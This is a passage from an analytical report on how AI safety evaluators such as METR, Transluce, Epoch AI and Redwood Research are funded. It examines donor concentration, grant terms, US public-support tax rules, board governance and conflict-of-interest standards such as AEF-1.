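The likelihood of this depends on how many donors there are. Three hundred employees making modest gifts are unlikely to all stop giving at once, but a single rich donor could decide to stop within days. Transluce's policy gives the percentages but not the number of donors or the size of the largest gift, either of which would help readers judge the risk.

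METR takes the opposite approach and "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". An outsider can understand this rule immediately, and METR doesn't have to judge anyone's motives. But METR gives up a group of donors that supplied 38% of Transluce's revenue. It will forgo more money if the founders and their staff start giving on the scale they have promised, and METR already says that fundraising limits its hiring.

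METR's rule doesn't keep out all AI wealth. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and donors who follow the recommendations of the Tallinn-backed Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR also receives money from pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's. An employee who gives to a pool without mentioning METR arguably hasn't directed a donation to METR, so the rule's wording may allow some of these gifts.

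Transluce's figures have a similar gap because they count only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, which leaves out early investors and former employees with shares. The share of Transluce's revenue that comes from AI fortunes could therefore be higher than 38%.

METR's rule seems worth its cost for an evaluator that companies and governments rely on for major risk assessments, and METR is well enough known to attract other donors. A new group with three staff may not be able to attract them, and for that group, publishing the percentages is far better than disclosing nothing.

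### Counting funders by the source of their wealth

Economists often measure the concentration of a market by squaring each firm's share and adding the squares. The same sum works for an evaluator's funders. If three funders provide 50%, 30% and 20% of the budget, the result is

0.50² + 0.30² + 0.20² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

Dividing 1 by 0.38 gives about 2.6. The evaluator's funding is as concentrated as if it came from 2.6 funders of equal size.

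But the two larger funders may both hold most of their wealth in the same AI company. A fall in its shares would then shrink both grants, and a damaging report could displease both donors. If they count as one funder with 80%, the sum is

0.80² + 0.20² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

and the effective number of funders drops to about 1.5. The evaluator still has three names on its website, but most of its money depends on one company's success.

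Treating the two as one is sometimes too harsh, because investors in the same company can disagree about it. A compromise is to add a term for each pair of funders, equal to 2 × overlap × one share × the other share. The overlap runs from 0, for unrelated interests, to 1, for identical ones. With an overlap of 0.5 between the two larger funders, the sum is

0.38 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.53

or about 1.9 equal funders. Nobody can measure the overlap precisely, so an evaluator that publishes this number should give a range, here from 1.5 to 2.6.

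Coefficient Giving supplied more than nine-tenths of the donations for which Epoch AI gives an amount. As a rough estimate from these incomplete disclosures, Epoch AI has had no more than about 1.2 effective donors since 2022 (1 divided by the square of 0.9), excluding its company contracts.

Counting all Anthropic employees as one donor and all OpenAI employees as another, Transluce had about 2 effective funders in 2025 if the remaining 62% of its revenue came from a single source, and about 9 if it came from a great many small ones. That range is wide enough to be a good reason to publish a fuller breakdown.

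Grouping donors by the source of their wealth can only raise the measured concentration, so the 2026 ICML study's map of evaluators' funders would probably look more concentrated if funders were grouped this way. But the calculation misses influence that doesn't come from money. A company that gives 5% of an evaluator's budget and also decides whether the evaluator can test its next model has far more influence than its share of the funding suggests.

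### Bak-Coleman's objection

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argued on November 28 that such ties undermine evaluators' claims to be independent. He was responding to an open letter about outsiders who work inside AI companies to assess them. In the letter, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, said companies should rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman asked whether the Forum's own members would qualify.

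He drew a map of their money and careers. In the pattern he describes, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. His main example is Page Hedley, who runs a member organisation called Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a Georgetown University research centre funded by effective altruist donors, and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most beneficial ways to use money and careers.)

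Bak-Coleman then applies a test from METR's own conflict policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the facts would trust an assessment materially less. He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and that a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the inspectors. Most people would be suspicious, and he thinks they should be equally suspicious here. He anticipates the reply that donors have moved their stakes into charities and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that the overall structure matters more than any individual's intentions, and that the public must also see the evaluators as independent.

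His strongest point is about public trust. Even careful inspection can't reassure people who don't believe the inspector. The Forum itself raised the question of independence by making it a condition of the job.

The map itself is less persuasive because it makes very different ties look alike. One of Bak-Coleman's examples is a METR board member who used to advise Transluce. That tie may encourage the two evaluators to think alike, but it doesn't give either one a stake in an AI company. The map also puts METR, which turns down employees' donations, in the same web as Transluce, which got 38% of its revenue from such donations. Bak-Coleman says that the map isn't exhaustive, that he used AI extensively to make it, and that he would like to hear about errors.

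His oil comparison fits Moskovitz only if the donor behind "Carboniferous Giving" is also an early Shell investor who has given his shares to a nonprofit and is telling newspapers that Shell should drill more slowly. Readers who knew this might still want a different inspector, but they would probably be less sure which way this one was biased.

### The dispute over the UN's AI panel

The United Nations had heard a similar argument two months earlier. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews evidence about AI for governments and published a preliminary report in July 2026. The panel has 40 members from universities, business, government and civil society. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*.

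On September 25, the British newspaper Byline Times reported that the AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that the panel assessed. The article, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), says that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts".

The panel also has a more direct link to the industry, since one of its members, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind (New Vision, *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, 2026). A salary from a company under review is a clearer conflict of interest than a past grant from one of its investors. The panel would lose some expertise if it excluded everyone from industry, so it needs a clear rule about which subjects such members may work on.

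Governments made such a rule harder to write. The document that set up the panel didn't specify how it would decide on its procedures, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of all member states that decides on procedures, including conflict-of-interest policies. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) had already complained in July, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, that the panel's report left open how the panel secured and demonstrated its independence. The complaint applies whoever the donors are, and answering it early would have left the panel better prepared for September.

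Only one of these criticisms concerns the content of the panel's work. The flyingpenguin blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* objects to a passage on dangerous hacking abilities. The passage supports its claims about Anthropic's Mythos model with two Anthropic web pages and a blog post by a participant in Glasswing, the Anthropic project connected with the model. The flyingpenguin post calls this a closed circle of interested parties.

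This is a fair criticism, and the panel should at least have warned readers about the sourcing. But it isn't evidence that a donor interfered. The panel may have used Anthropic's account because it was the easiest to find, or because few outsiders had been able to test the model.

### Ties and altered findings

There is strong evidence, much of it from the people involved, of financial and personal ties between donors, AI companies and evaluators. The evidence that these ties have changed a finding is much weaker. Bak-Coleman makes an argument about structure and public trust but doesn't identify an altered result, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no sign that Karnofsky had influenced a grant.

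Defenders can also point to criticism of donors' companies. SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, while Tallinn was SaferAI's main funder. This is decent evidence that Tallinn doesn't forbid criticism, but it doesn't show what score an evaluator without such a donor would have given Anthropic. Anthropic also still ranked first, which may matter more than the score to a company that wants to look safer than its rivals.

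The accusation that evaluators serve their donors is also hard to test, because critics can read almost any finding as helpful to the donor. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* treats evaluators' silence about extinction as comfortable for their funders. But a warning about a model's hacking skills could also help Anthropic by advertising a powerful product, even though it could hurt the company by inviting regulation.

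A useful test would predict the direction of any bias in advance. Researchers could test whether evaluators with Anthropic-linked donors rate Anthropic more favourably, relative to its rivals, than other evaluators do. If the first group scored Anthropic 8 points ahead of OpenAI on average and the second scored it 3 points ahead, the 5-point difference would need an explanation. Both groups would have to evaluate the same models with similar tests, and with so few evaluators, the result might depend on one or two of them. Even a weak comparison would be more informative than another map of personal connections.

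Evaluators' most practical defence for taking money from donors with AI wealth is that few other people will fund them. In June 2024, *An update from Good Ventures* announced that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation would leave a handful of causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and would not expand into new ones in the near term. In a follow-up from Open Philanthropy's side, the author joked that Moskovitz gave more to his favourite causes than anyone else on Earth. Coefficient Giving has appealed for more funders in AI safety. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety group, describing the field as having "effectively one big funder". The group asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million and didn't get it.

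If an evaluator has to choose between AI-linked money and closing down, taking the money is probably better for the public, because closing would end its criticism altogether. But the shortage of donors also worsens the conflict of interest. An evaluator with a single funder always has to consider how that funder will react, even if the funder has never complained, whereas it could risk offending one funder if it had ten to choose from.

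## Grant terms and governance that protect an evaluator

A donor can give up some of its power over an evaluator in advance by writing limits into the grant agreement. The evaluator can add its own protections through its board and its process for approving reports. The case for most of these measures rests on reasoning and on practice elsewhere, since no one has run an experiment like Gujarat's on AI grants.

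### Money without instructions

A recipient may spend an unrestricted grant on any part of its mission, so an evaluator that suspects a serious flaw in a new model can drop its planned work and investigate without asking anyone. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records one such grant, of $2,178,700, to an organisation that tests the alignment and safety of AI models. About 93% of the money that Epoch AI lists from Coefficient Giving was also general support. The rest paid for computing, a data-centre tracker and improvements to FrontierMath.

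A donor who grants this freedom gives up its say over the subject. Someone who cares mainly about biological weapons may end up funding a mathematics test. Donors will therefore keep making restricted grants, and an evaluator can accept these if unrestricted money covers its core staff and rent. Adan and colleagues warn that project grants are poorly suited to standing evaluation capacity, which applies most to groups with no other funding.

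Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by technology companies, civil society groups and academic institutions, applies the same idea to company money. Its first funders were Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* says the organisation always treats "primary corporate funding" as general operating support and legally classes it as a charitable contribution, which the company can't earmark or exchange for goods or services. The stated purpose is to keep corporate funders from influencing the agenda or particular programmes.

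This prevents a company such as Microsoft from paying for a report on a topic that suits it. But the word "primary" still allows companies to give other money on other terms. Corporate partners also contribute annually, so a company that dislikes the agenda can decline to give again, even though it can't redirect its current gift.

Multi-year grants reduce that threat by making renewals less frequent. An evaluator with a three-year grant can publish a harsh report in the first year and still have two years to produce other good work before the donor decides whether to renew. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes the founder of Coordinal Research living on his savings through six-month grant cycles, with no contact from the funder during a cycle. Long grants also carry a risk for the donor, who may be stuck with a weak evaluator or miss a better one.

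### Findings, publication and payment

No funder should be able to approve or block a finding. A funder may still notice factual errors in a draft, so a workable clause would give it, say, ten working days to point them out and leave every decision about changes to the evaluator. The evaluator could publish the funder's comments alongside the report. The wording matters because a ban on only "improper" influence, like the one in the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's revised agreement, requires someone to decide what is improper.

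A donor that cannot veto publication may end up funding a report it thinks is wrong. It can say so publicly, which is better than blocking the report because readers can then judge the dispute.

Even with a ban on vetoes, an evaluator can withhold an awkward result. To prevent this, the grant can require the evaluator to announce each funded test before it starts and publish the results by a fixed date, so that outsiders would notice a missing report. The requirement needs exceptions for details that would help someone build a weapon, held-out test items and a company's legitimate secrets. To keep those exceptions narrow, the grant could still require the evaluator to publish at least the question, the overall conclusion and a description of what it left out. The main drawback of a duty to publish is that some companies will refuse to cooperate with an evaluator bound by it.

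Payment should never depend on what the evaluator finds. Donors often pay grants in instalments, and a vague milestone such as "demonstrates the risk" or "shows policy impact" rewards a particular answer. Alarming results can be as valuable to a safety foundation as reassuring ones are to a company. Grant terms can avoid both the vagueness and the bias by making an instalment due when the evaluator publishes a complete report, whatever its conclusion. The donor must then pay in full for uninteresting results, including tests that find nothing.

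A bonus for accuracy, like the one in the Gujarat experiment, suits only tests where a second team can check the answer, such as fixed benchmarks.

### Redwood Research's missing revenue

Redwood Research is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how people can manage AI systems that might act against human interests. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* opens with the drop in Redwood's revenue from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Both figures match the tax filings, but they are misleading.

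| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13,900,000 | $2,341,569 | $11,562,679 |
| 2022 | $11,974,000 | $12,759,191 | $10,853,382 |
| 2023 | $9,398,000 | $12,590,834 | $8,298,895 |
| 2024 | $9,659 | $2,922,498 | $6,497,522 |

These figures come from ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, a summary of the filings. Redwood uses accrual accounting, according to the fuller tax data on the website Siviq. Under this method, a nonprofit generally records a multi-year grant as revenue in the year it receives the promise, even if much of the cash arrives later. It then spends the money on work in years when it reports little or no revenue.

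In August 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $10.7 million for Redwood over 18 months. The public filing hides donors' names, but Redwood almost certainly booked most or all of the grant as revenue in 2022. If Redwood had spread it evenly over the 18 months, about $7.1 million would have counted as revenue in 2023. Redwood also got a $5.3 million grant from Open Philanthropy that year. Together, these would come to $12.4 million, which is $3 million more than all the contributions Redwood reported for 2023.

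Redwood's 2023 figures also included money for Constellation, a shared workspace for AI researchers that Redwood had run and that became a separate organisation that year. Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center* records that Redwood passed on $4,341,360, mainly a grant restricted to Constellation's use. If Redwood booked that grant in the same year, nearly half of the $10 million in revenue was never available for its own research.

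Redwood received almost no new donations in 2024, which accounting alone doesn't explain. Donors owed it only $75,586 in pledges and grants at the start of the year, so it wasn't collecting large instalments of earlier grants. It also reported no fundraising costs. The filing doesn't show whether donors turned Redwood down or whether it hadn't asked.

Redwood funded 2024 from money it already had. It ended the year with $6.1 million in cash, slightly more than it began with, probably because it settled accounts with Constellation. That was enough for about two years at its 2024 spending rate. But it had also become much smaller. Excluding grants to other organisations, its spending fell from $7.5 million to $2.2 million, though some of the earlier costs had belonged to Constellation.

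*Who Funds the Watchdogs* acknowledged that the end of a grant cycle might explain the drop. It also reported that Redwood's assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years. That entire decline actually happened in 2024, but $3.6 million of it was matched by a drop in Redwood's liabilities, and its net assets shrank by only 22%.

An evaluator could prevent this kind of confusion by publishing the period each grant covers. Epoch AI's otherwise detailed list gives dates and amounts but no durations, so readers can't tell whether the $22.7 million it received in October 2026 has to last one year or four.

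### Notice and reserves

Foundations sometimes make a final grant to an organization they will stop funding. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, $1,866,559 for about a year of operations (*Center for AI Safety Exit Grant*, 2023). Such a grant would protect an evaluator better if the funder promised it at the outset. When deciding whether to publish something unwelcome, the evaluator would then know that it would have a year to find another donor if the funder left. The drawback is that the funder may have to pay for a year of work it no longer considers the best use of its money.

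Reserves give similar protection without relying on the funder's goodwill. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025), a research group, aims to keep 12 months of spending in reserve. *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?* describes a small AI safety organisation without such a reserve. Apart was trying to raise $954,800 in 21 days to pay for eight staff and other costs for about a year, and said it might have to close or shrink drastically. A group in that position can hardly be selective about whose money it takes.

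How long a reserve lasts depends on how much of the evaluator's income disappears. If spending and other donations stay the same,

months covered = reserve in months of spending ÷ share of income lost

An evaluator with six months' spending in reserve has less than seven months to replace a donor who provided 90% of its income, and two years to replace one who provided 25%. A year's notice adds 12 months in either case, so a funder that wants to keep providing most of an evaluator's income ought to offer longer notice or a larger reserve.

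An organization with many donors can still have an unsteady income. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on catastrophic risks from AI, raised about $1.8 million from about 350 donors in its 2025 fundraiser. Of that money, 71% arrived on or after December 25, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Even with $1.6 million in matching funds, MIRI fell well short of its $6 million target. Before large new gifts arrived, it expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, which would have taken staff time away from other work.

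When an evaluator keeps money in reserve, its donors see less testing done now. A foundation can help by letting grantees save part of each grant and by not cutting the next grant because they have savings. Grantees should keep their reserves in safe assets, because AI stocks like those Epoch AI holds could fall at the same time as the wealth of donors who made their money from AI.

### A ceiling on one funder's share

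An evaluator could promise that no funder will provide more than, say, 40% of its income. It could then survive the loss of any of them, and each funder would know it. But a strict ceiling is very costly when other donors are scarce. If the other donors give *D* in total and the ceiling is *c*, the evaluator can accept at most

*D* × *c* ÷ (1 − *c*)

from the largest funder. Epoch AI's list shows about $2.2 million from donors other than Coefficient Giving since 2022, counting only gifts with stated amounts. With a 40% ceiling, and leaving out company contracts, Epoch AI could have accepted about $1.5 million from Coefficient Giving over the whole period. It accepted $47.8 million.

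No sensible evaluator would refuse $46 million to satisfy such a rule, so a target that falls over several years is more realistic, especially if the main funder helps the evaluator meet it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund provided the $1.6 million match in MIRI's fundraiser, which rewarded MIRI for gifts from others. Several funders can also commit at about the same time. In 2025, the research nonprofit FAR.AI secured over $30 million from supporters including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Having many funders helps less if one of them provides most of the money, so evaluators should publish each funder's share.

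An evaluator may need to cap the combined donations of donors who share an interest. A hundred employees of one AI company could each give less than 1% of the evaluator's budget and together provide most of it. METR once limited all donations from AI companies' employees to less than half of its funding and excluded senior decision-makers. That limit was generous, but it rightly applied to the employees' combined donations. According to *Why donate?*, METR now accepts no donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

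The ceiling also has to apply to the person or foundation that decides to make a grant, even if another organization pays it. Cause IQ's *Redwood Research Group* lists $10.7 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and $5.3 million from the National Philanthropic Trust. The amounts match the grants Open Philanthropy recommended. Anyone who applied a ceiling to the names in those records would count two funders, although in practice one foundation chose both grants.

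### The US public-support test

Under US tax law, a charity is either a public charity or a private foundation, and a donation-funded evaluator usually wants to be a public charity. To qualify as publicly supported, it normally has to get at least a third of its total support from governments, the general public and other public charities, measured over the current tax year and the four before it (IRS, *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)*, 2025).

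One donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of total support, although the full amount is included in the total. The cap applies to individuals, companies and private foundations, and the IRS treats certain related donors, such as spouses, as one. Suppose an evaluator gets $50 million over five years, including $30 million from a private foundation. The cap is $1 million, so only $1 million of the foundation's gift counts as public support. The evaluator needs about $16.7 million of public support, a third of the total, so about $15.7 million must come from other sources that count.

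| Where the $50 million comes from | Public support | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million from a private foundation, $20 million from governments and small donors | $21 million | 42% |
| $30 million from a private foundation, $10 million from another, $10 million from governments and small donors | $12 million | 24% |
| $30 million from a public charity, $10 million from a private foundation, $10 million from governments and small donors | $41 million | 82% |

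In the table, no small donor gives more than $1 million. The evaluator in the second row fails the one-third test but can still qualify, because an organisation with at least 10% public support can legally qualify by showing from its circumstances that it serves the public and has its support. The IRS also lets organisations exclude "unusual grants" from the calculation. These are large, unexpected gifts from disinterested donors that would otherwise endanger the organisation's status.

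The third row does so much better because the 2% cap generally doesn't apply to grants from publicly supported charities. Those charities have had to show broad support themselves, so the law treats their money as coming indirectly from the public. But under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1.170A–9* (2014), the cap does apply if a donor has "expressly or impliedly earmarked" the money for the final recipient, so a billionaire can't avoid it by giving $30 million to a public charity with instructions to pass it to one evaluator.

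Redwood's filing shows how much a grant's route can affect public support. Redwood reported $22.0 million of public support out of $35.7 million, or 62%, and a total of $13.3 million in donors' gifts above the 2% cap. Capping both the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and National Philanthropic Trust grants would alone have produced a larger excess, so at least one must have counted in full, and probably both did. If the $16 million had instead come directly from one private foundation, Redwood's public support would have been below 20%.

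Redwood didn't yet need to pass the test, which doesn't fully apply in a charity's first five years. The filing doesn't show why Redwood treated the grants as not earmarked, and a recommendation from Open Philanthropy isn't necessarily an instruction. But the example shows that a charity can report a high public-support figure and still depend heavily on one foundation's judgement.

The test also doesn't account for the interests that matter most in AI evaluation. It caps a gift from OpenAI at the same 2% as one from a foundation with no AI holdings. The calculation mostly excludes fees for work that serves the charity's mission, so an evaluator could earn much of its income from AI companies and still pass, as long as it didn't rely on fees for almost all of its income. The cap applies to gifts from trade associations but not to government grants. IRS guidance allows support from foreign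 governments to count too, which could help an American evaluator with a grant from Britain's AI Security Institute.

A charity that fails the test two years running becomes a private foundation for tax purposes, so it has to file a different return and pay tax on its net investment income. That's a nuisance and a reason to look for more donors, but the evaluator can carry on testing. The IRS has a separate class for organisations that test products for public safety, and doesn't treat them as private foundations even if they lack broad support. An AI evaluator might argue that it belongs in this class, but it would need a ruling first.

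### Pay that can compete

Even an evaluator whose funder gives it full freedom can remain dependent on the industry if its best people can't afford to stay. Staff who expect to work for Anthropic or OpenAI next year have a reason to soften their criticism of those companies. Grant terms should therefore let evaluators set salaries based on what AI companies pay, without the caps that some donors might apply to other charities.

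Redwood did something similar when setting pay. It used an outside pay study, salaries for machine-learning engineers in the San Francisco area, and published nonprofit salaries, including OpenAI's. It also considered offers its staff had received elsewhere. Its chief scientist's base pay was $314,922 in 2024. Ten researchers at that salary would cost $3.1 million a year before benefits, more than Redwood's total spending that year.

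Even this won't match a company that also gives employees valuable shares. High salaries can make a nonprofit look wasteful, sometimes unfairly. Siviq's automated profile lists Redwood's top pay as 1,462% of revenue, which mostly shows that 2024 revenue was a poor basis for comparison. A foundation that approves competitive pay has to be ready to defend it and to fund fewer people.

### Boards and scientific committees

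An evaluator's board hires its director and approves its budget, so whoever controls the board can influence the work without editing its reports. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky was both Redwood's treasurer and one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives. Open Philanthropy's grant that August made up 89% of the contributions Redwood received for the year. He left Redwood's board in November 2023.

A funder on the board can spot problems early and help with hiring. But the other directors may find it hard to support a decision that their main donor's representative opposes. Redwood's conflict-of-interest policy requires directors to disclose a financial interest in a contract or transaction and leaves the approval to directors without one. Foundation executives don't profit personally from a grant, so a policy limited to financial interests may not cover their conflict. An evaluator could close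 this gap by letting major funders attend board meetings only as observers.

Small boards make recusal difficult. By 2024, Redwood's board had three voting members, two of them independent. If two members of a three-person board recuse themselves because of a conflict of interest, one person makes the decision, whereas a seven-person board would still have five people to make it.

Partnership on AI must have equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits. This suits an organisation that exists to bring both sides together, but it would be a poor model for an evaluator. The companies under test would hold half the votes on its strategy and budget, so the nonprofit directors could never outvote them. A more useful Partnership on AI rule bars directors from deciding the substance or outcome of individual projects, even when a recommendation might hurt a founding company's profits.

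Tax law somewhat encourages broader boards. For a charity that relies on the 10% route, having a board of public officials, experts and community leaders, rather than one that represents a few donors' private interests, counts as evidence of public support. Regularly publishing studies that scholars or the public widely use also counts.

If directors stay out of individual findings, someone else has to check them. A separate scientific committee could approve the test plan before anyone saw results, review changes to the plan, and confirm that the final report's conclusions followed from the evidence. Its members would serve fixed terms, and the board could remove them only for reasons set out in advance. They wouldn't take part in fundraising or know which donors were due to renew. If a member disagreed with a report, the evaluator would publish the dissent.

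The committee would be most valuable for reviewing evaluation plans. Cochrane found that industry-sponsored trials could pass the standard quality checks and still favour their sponsors, so checking only the finished report may be too late. But evaluators don't have time for a committee review when a company offers them two weeks with a model before release. The committee also needs experts without ties to the industry, and a group with three staff may not find any. Several small evaluators could share one committee.

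### Conflicts inside the foundation

A funder needs similar protections, because its staff can favour a company without speaking to an evaluator. Suppose a programme officer's husband holds a large stake in an AI company. Sitting out the vote on a grant to evaluate that company isn't enough, because by then she may have influenced the budget, the criteria for the call for proposals and the choice of applicants. She should recuse herself from the planning stage onward, and a colleague who doesn't report to her should take over the whole decision.

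Recusal is difficult in so small a field. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites a review that found only a few dozen people making AI safety grants worldwide, many of them junior. It also reports that Coefficient Giving expected one new hire to direct more than $30 million in the first year. Recusing someone in that position could leave nobody who knows enough to judge an application. Outside reviewers could help, as long as the foundation checks them for conflicts of interest too.

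Recusal also doesn't help when the foundation or its main donor holds the stake, because all the staff work for the interested party. Written renewal criteria, agreed when the grant begins, are more useful in that case. If the foundation later drops an evaluator that has criticised one of the donor's companies, an outside reviewer can compare the decision with the criteria. The foundation could still end its funding, but it would have to explain the decision to the reviewer.

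### Accountability for poor work

All these terms could also protect a bad evaluator. A donor that can't veto a report, must pay regardless of the results and has promised a year's notice may spend several years funding careless tests. Independence from donors doesn't make an evaluator careful either. Epoch AI kept its right to publish scores on FrontierMath but failed to tell many of its mathematicians that OpenAI was funding the benchmark.

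A funder can demand good work without controlling the conclusions, such as whether a model passes. It can require a published test plan, release of the data where this is safe, review by outside experts and occasional reruns by another team. It can also ask for audited accounts, which Redwood did not have, according to its 2024 filing. Gujarat's auditors became more accurate when they faced surprise checks and the plants they judged had less control over them.

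A funder who dislikes a finding can always call the work poor. Outside reviewers reduce this risk if the funder isn't the only one choosing them and if they judge the method before they see the result. They can't remove it, because experts disagree about what makes a good test of deception or sabotage, and a funder can find respectable reasons for taking the side that suits it.

The objection is strongest for an evaluator with no track record. A foundation could reasonably start with a one- or two-year grant for a defined project, as long as the evaluator controls its findings and gets paid whatever the results. After a good outside review, the foundation could offer unrestricted money for three years or more. For an established evaluator, the greater danger is a donor that can cut off most of its income at short notice, so longer grants are worth the risk of wasting some money.

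## Conflict-of-interest rules and their gaps

A grant agreement can keep a donor away from an evaluator's findings, but the people who run the tests may have their own ties to the company being tested, such as a job they left last year or a spouse who works there. Such a tie is a conflict of interest if it could bias the tester's judgement, or if a reasonable outsider would think it could. Evaluators handle conflicts mainly through disclosure, which tells readers about the tie, and recusal, which takes the person off that evaluation.

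### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1) on December 4, 2025. It consists of a standard and a checklist, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, is AEF-1's first-named author. The launch event page, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from Transluce, METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the research organisation RAND and several universities.

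Three of AEF-1's requirements matter most for conflicts of interest. Under requirement 2.2, the company that made the system must not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", so a subsidiary of OpenAI couldn't count as an independent tester of OpenAI's models.

Requirement 2.3 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. METR's and Transluce's policies are very different, so two evaluators can both comply while treating the same tester differently.

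Under requirement 2.4, the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". The checklist breaks this into specific questions for each evaluation, including questions about a competitor's equity in the evaluator, shares held by a tester's spouse or dependants, and staff who also work for the company or its direct competitors.

The Forum went further in its September 2026 open letter on embedded evaluators, which Bak-Coleman later criticised. According to the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), frontier AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators or do other significant business with them. Evaluators should keep full editorial control and refuse any payment or reward that depends on their findings. They should be open about their methods, access and the broader terms of the work, and companies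 should give them the same access as highly privileged employees.

Well over 100 people signed the letter, but they did so in a personal capacity, so it doesn't commit their organisations to anything. It names AEF-1 as one example of how to codify such terms and says far more work is needed.

The letter also lists three early adopters of AEF-1: Transluce, in a mental health evaluation; METR, in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026; and SecureBio, in its principles. Staff from all three were listed as speakers at the launch event. Their adoption shows that the standard is usable, but wider support would be better evidence that people outside this group accept it. The EU's AI Office is working on the same problem and has presented a workshop report on evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators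 of General-Purpose AI models*.

### Three evaluators' policies

METR's policy relies on a general test, which Bak-Coleman borrowed to criticise the Forum's members. The test is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less if METR published the conflict in full. METR promises to mitigate conflicts where possible and to disclose in its reports any that remain. The word "materially" lets METR ignore trivial ties, such as a tester having once met an OpenAI engineer.

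A general test can catch ties that nobody thought to list. But METR's staff have to imagine how an outsider would react, and people who work near AI company employees may find such ties more ordinary than the public would. METR could ask a few people with no links to the field about the difficult cases.

Transluce has more specific rules for when it evaluates a particular system to provide public accountability or trust. Staff must report potential conflicts, and Transluce may then recuse them or supervise them more closely. At a minimum, it recuses anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependant. Transluce itself holds no equity in AI developers.

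Transluce allows paid evaluations but promises to disclose when an evaluation was paid for. It also requires the developer to disclose this, including when the developer uses the results to satisfy a regulator. The developer's disclosure is useful because a regulator may read only the developer's summary and not Transluce's report.

The wording still leaves Transluce some discretion. The policy defines "direct equity" but never uses the term in its rules, and it doesn't define a "significant" financial interest. A tester with $5,000 of a developer's shares could reasonably wonder whether to report them.

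Apollo Research generally wants companies to pay a fair market price for its work. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses fees that depend on the outcome. It also refuses separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

| | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from AI companies | None, but uses free tokens | Allowed, with the share of revenue published | Fees at market price, but no other grants or investments from clients |
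| Staff with a financial interest in the company tested | Mitigates the conflict where possible | Recuses them if the interest is significant | Recuses them |
| Past work for the company | Depends on the general test | Staff report potential conflicts, with no automatic recusal | Not in its published summary |
| Disclosure with the results | Any conflict it hasn't mitigated | Relevant conflicts, including funding from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees | Not in its published summary |

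If a tester's brother runs a safety team at the company under test, Transluce's minimum rule doesn't require the tester to recuse, because a brother is neither a spouse nor a dependant. METR's more general test probably covers him, but only METR knows how it applied that test, while a reader can check whether Transluce followed its rule. An evaluator could sensibly use both, with fixed rules for common cases and a general test for the rest.

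### Bak-Coleman's second essay

Some people involved with the Forum responded to Joe Bak-Coleman's map of evaluators' money and careers by pointing him to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on December 3, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard is full of loopholes.

Bak-Coleman imagines a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluator with money from the charity of their father, who has also invested in the company. During an evaluation, the company offers the man a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says no specific prompt in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

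The checklist may not cover job offers from the company under test, but requirement 2.4 of the standard is broader. Such an offer is plainly a potential conflict relevant to the evaluation, so an evaluator that hid one would break the standard. The gap in the checklist still matters because busy people tend to answer only the questions on a form.

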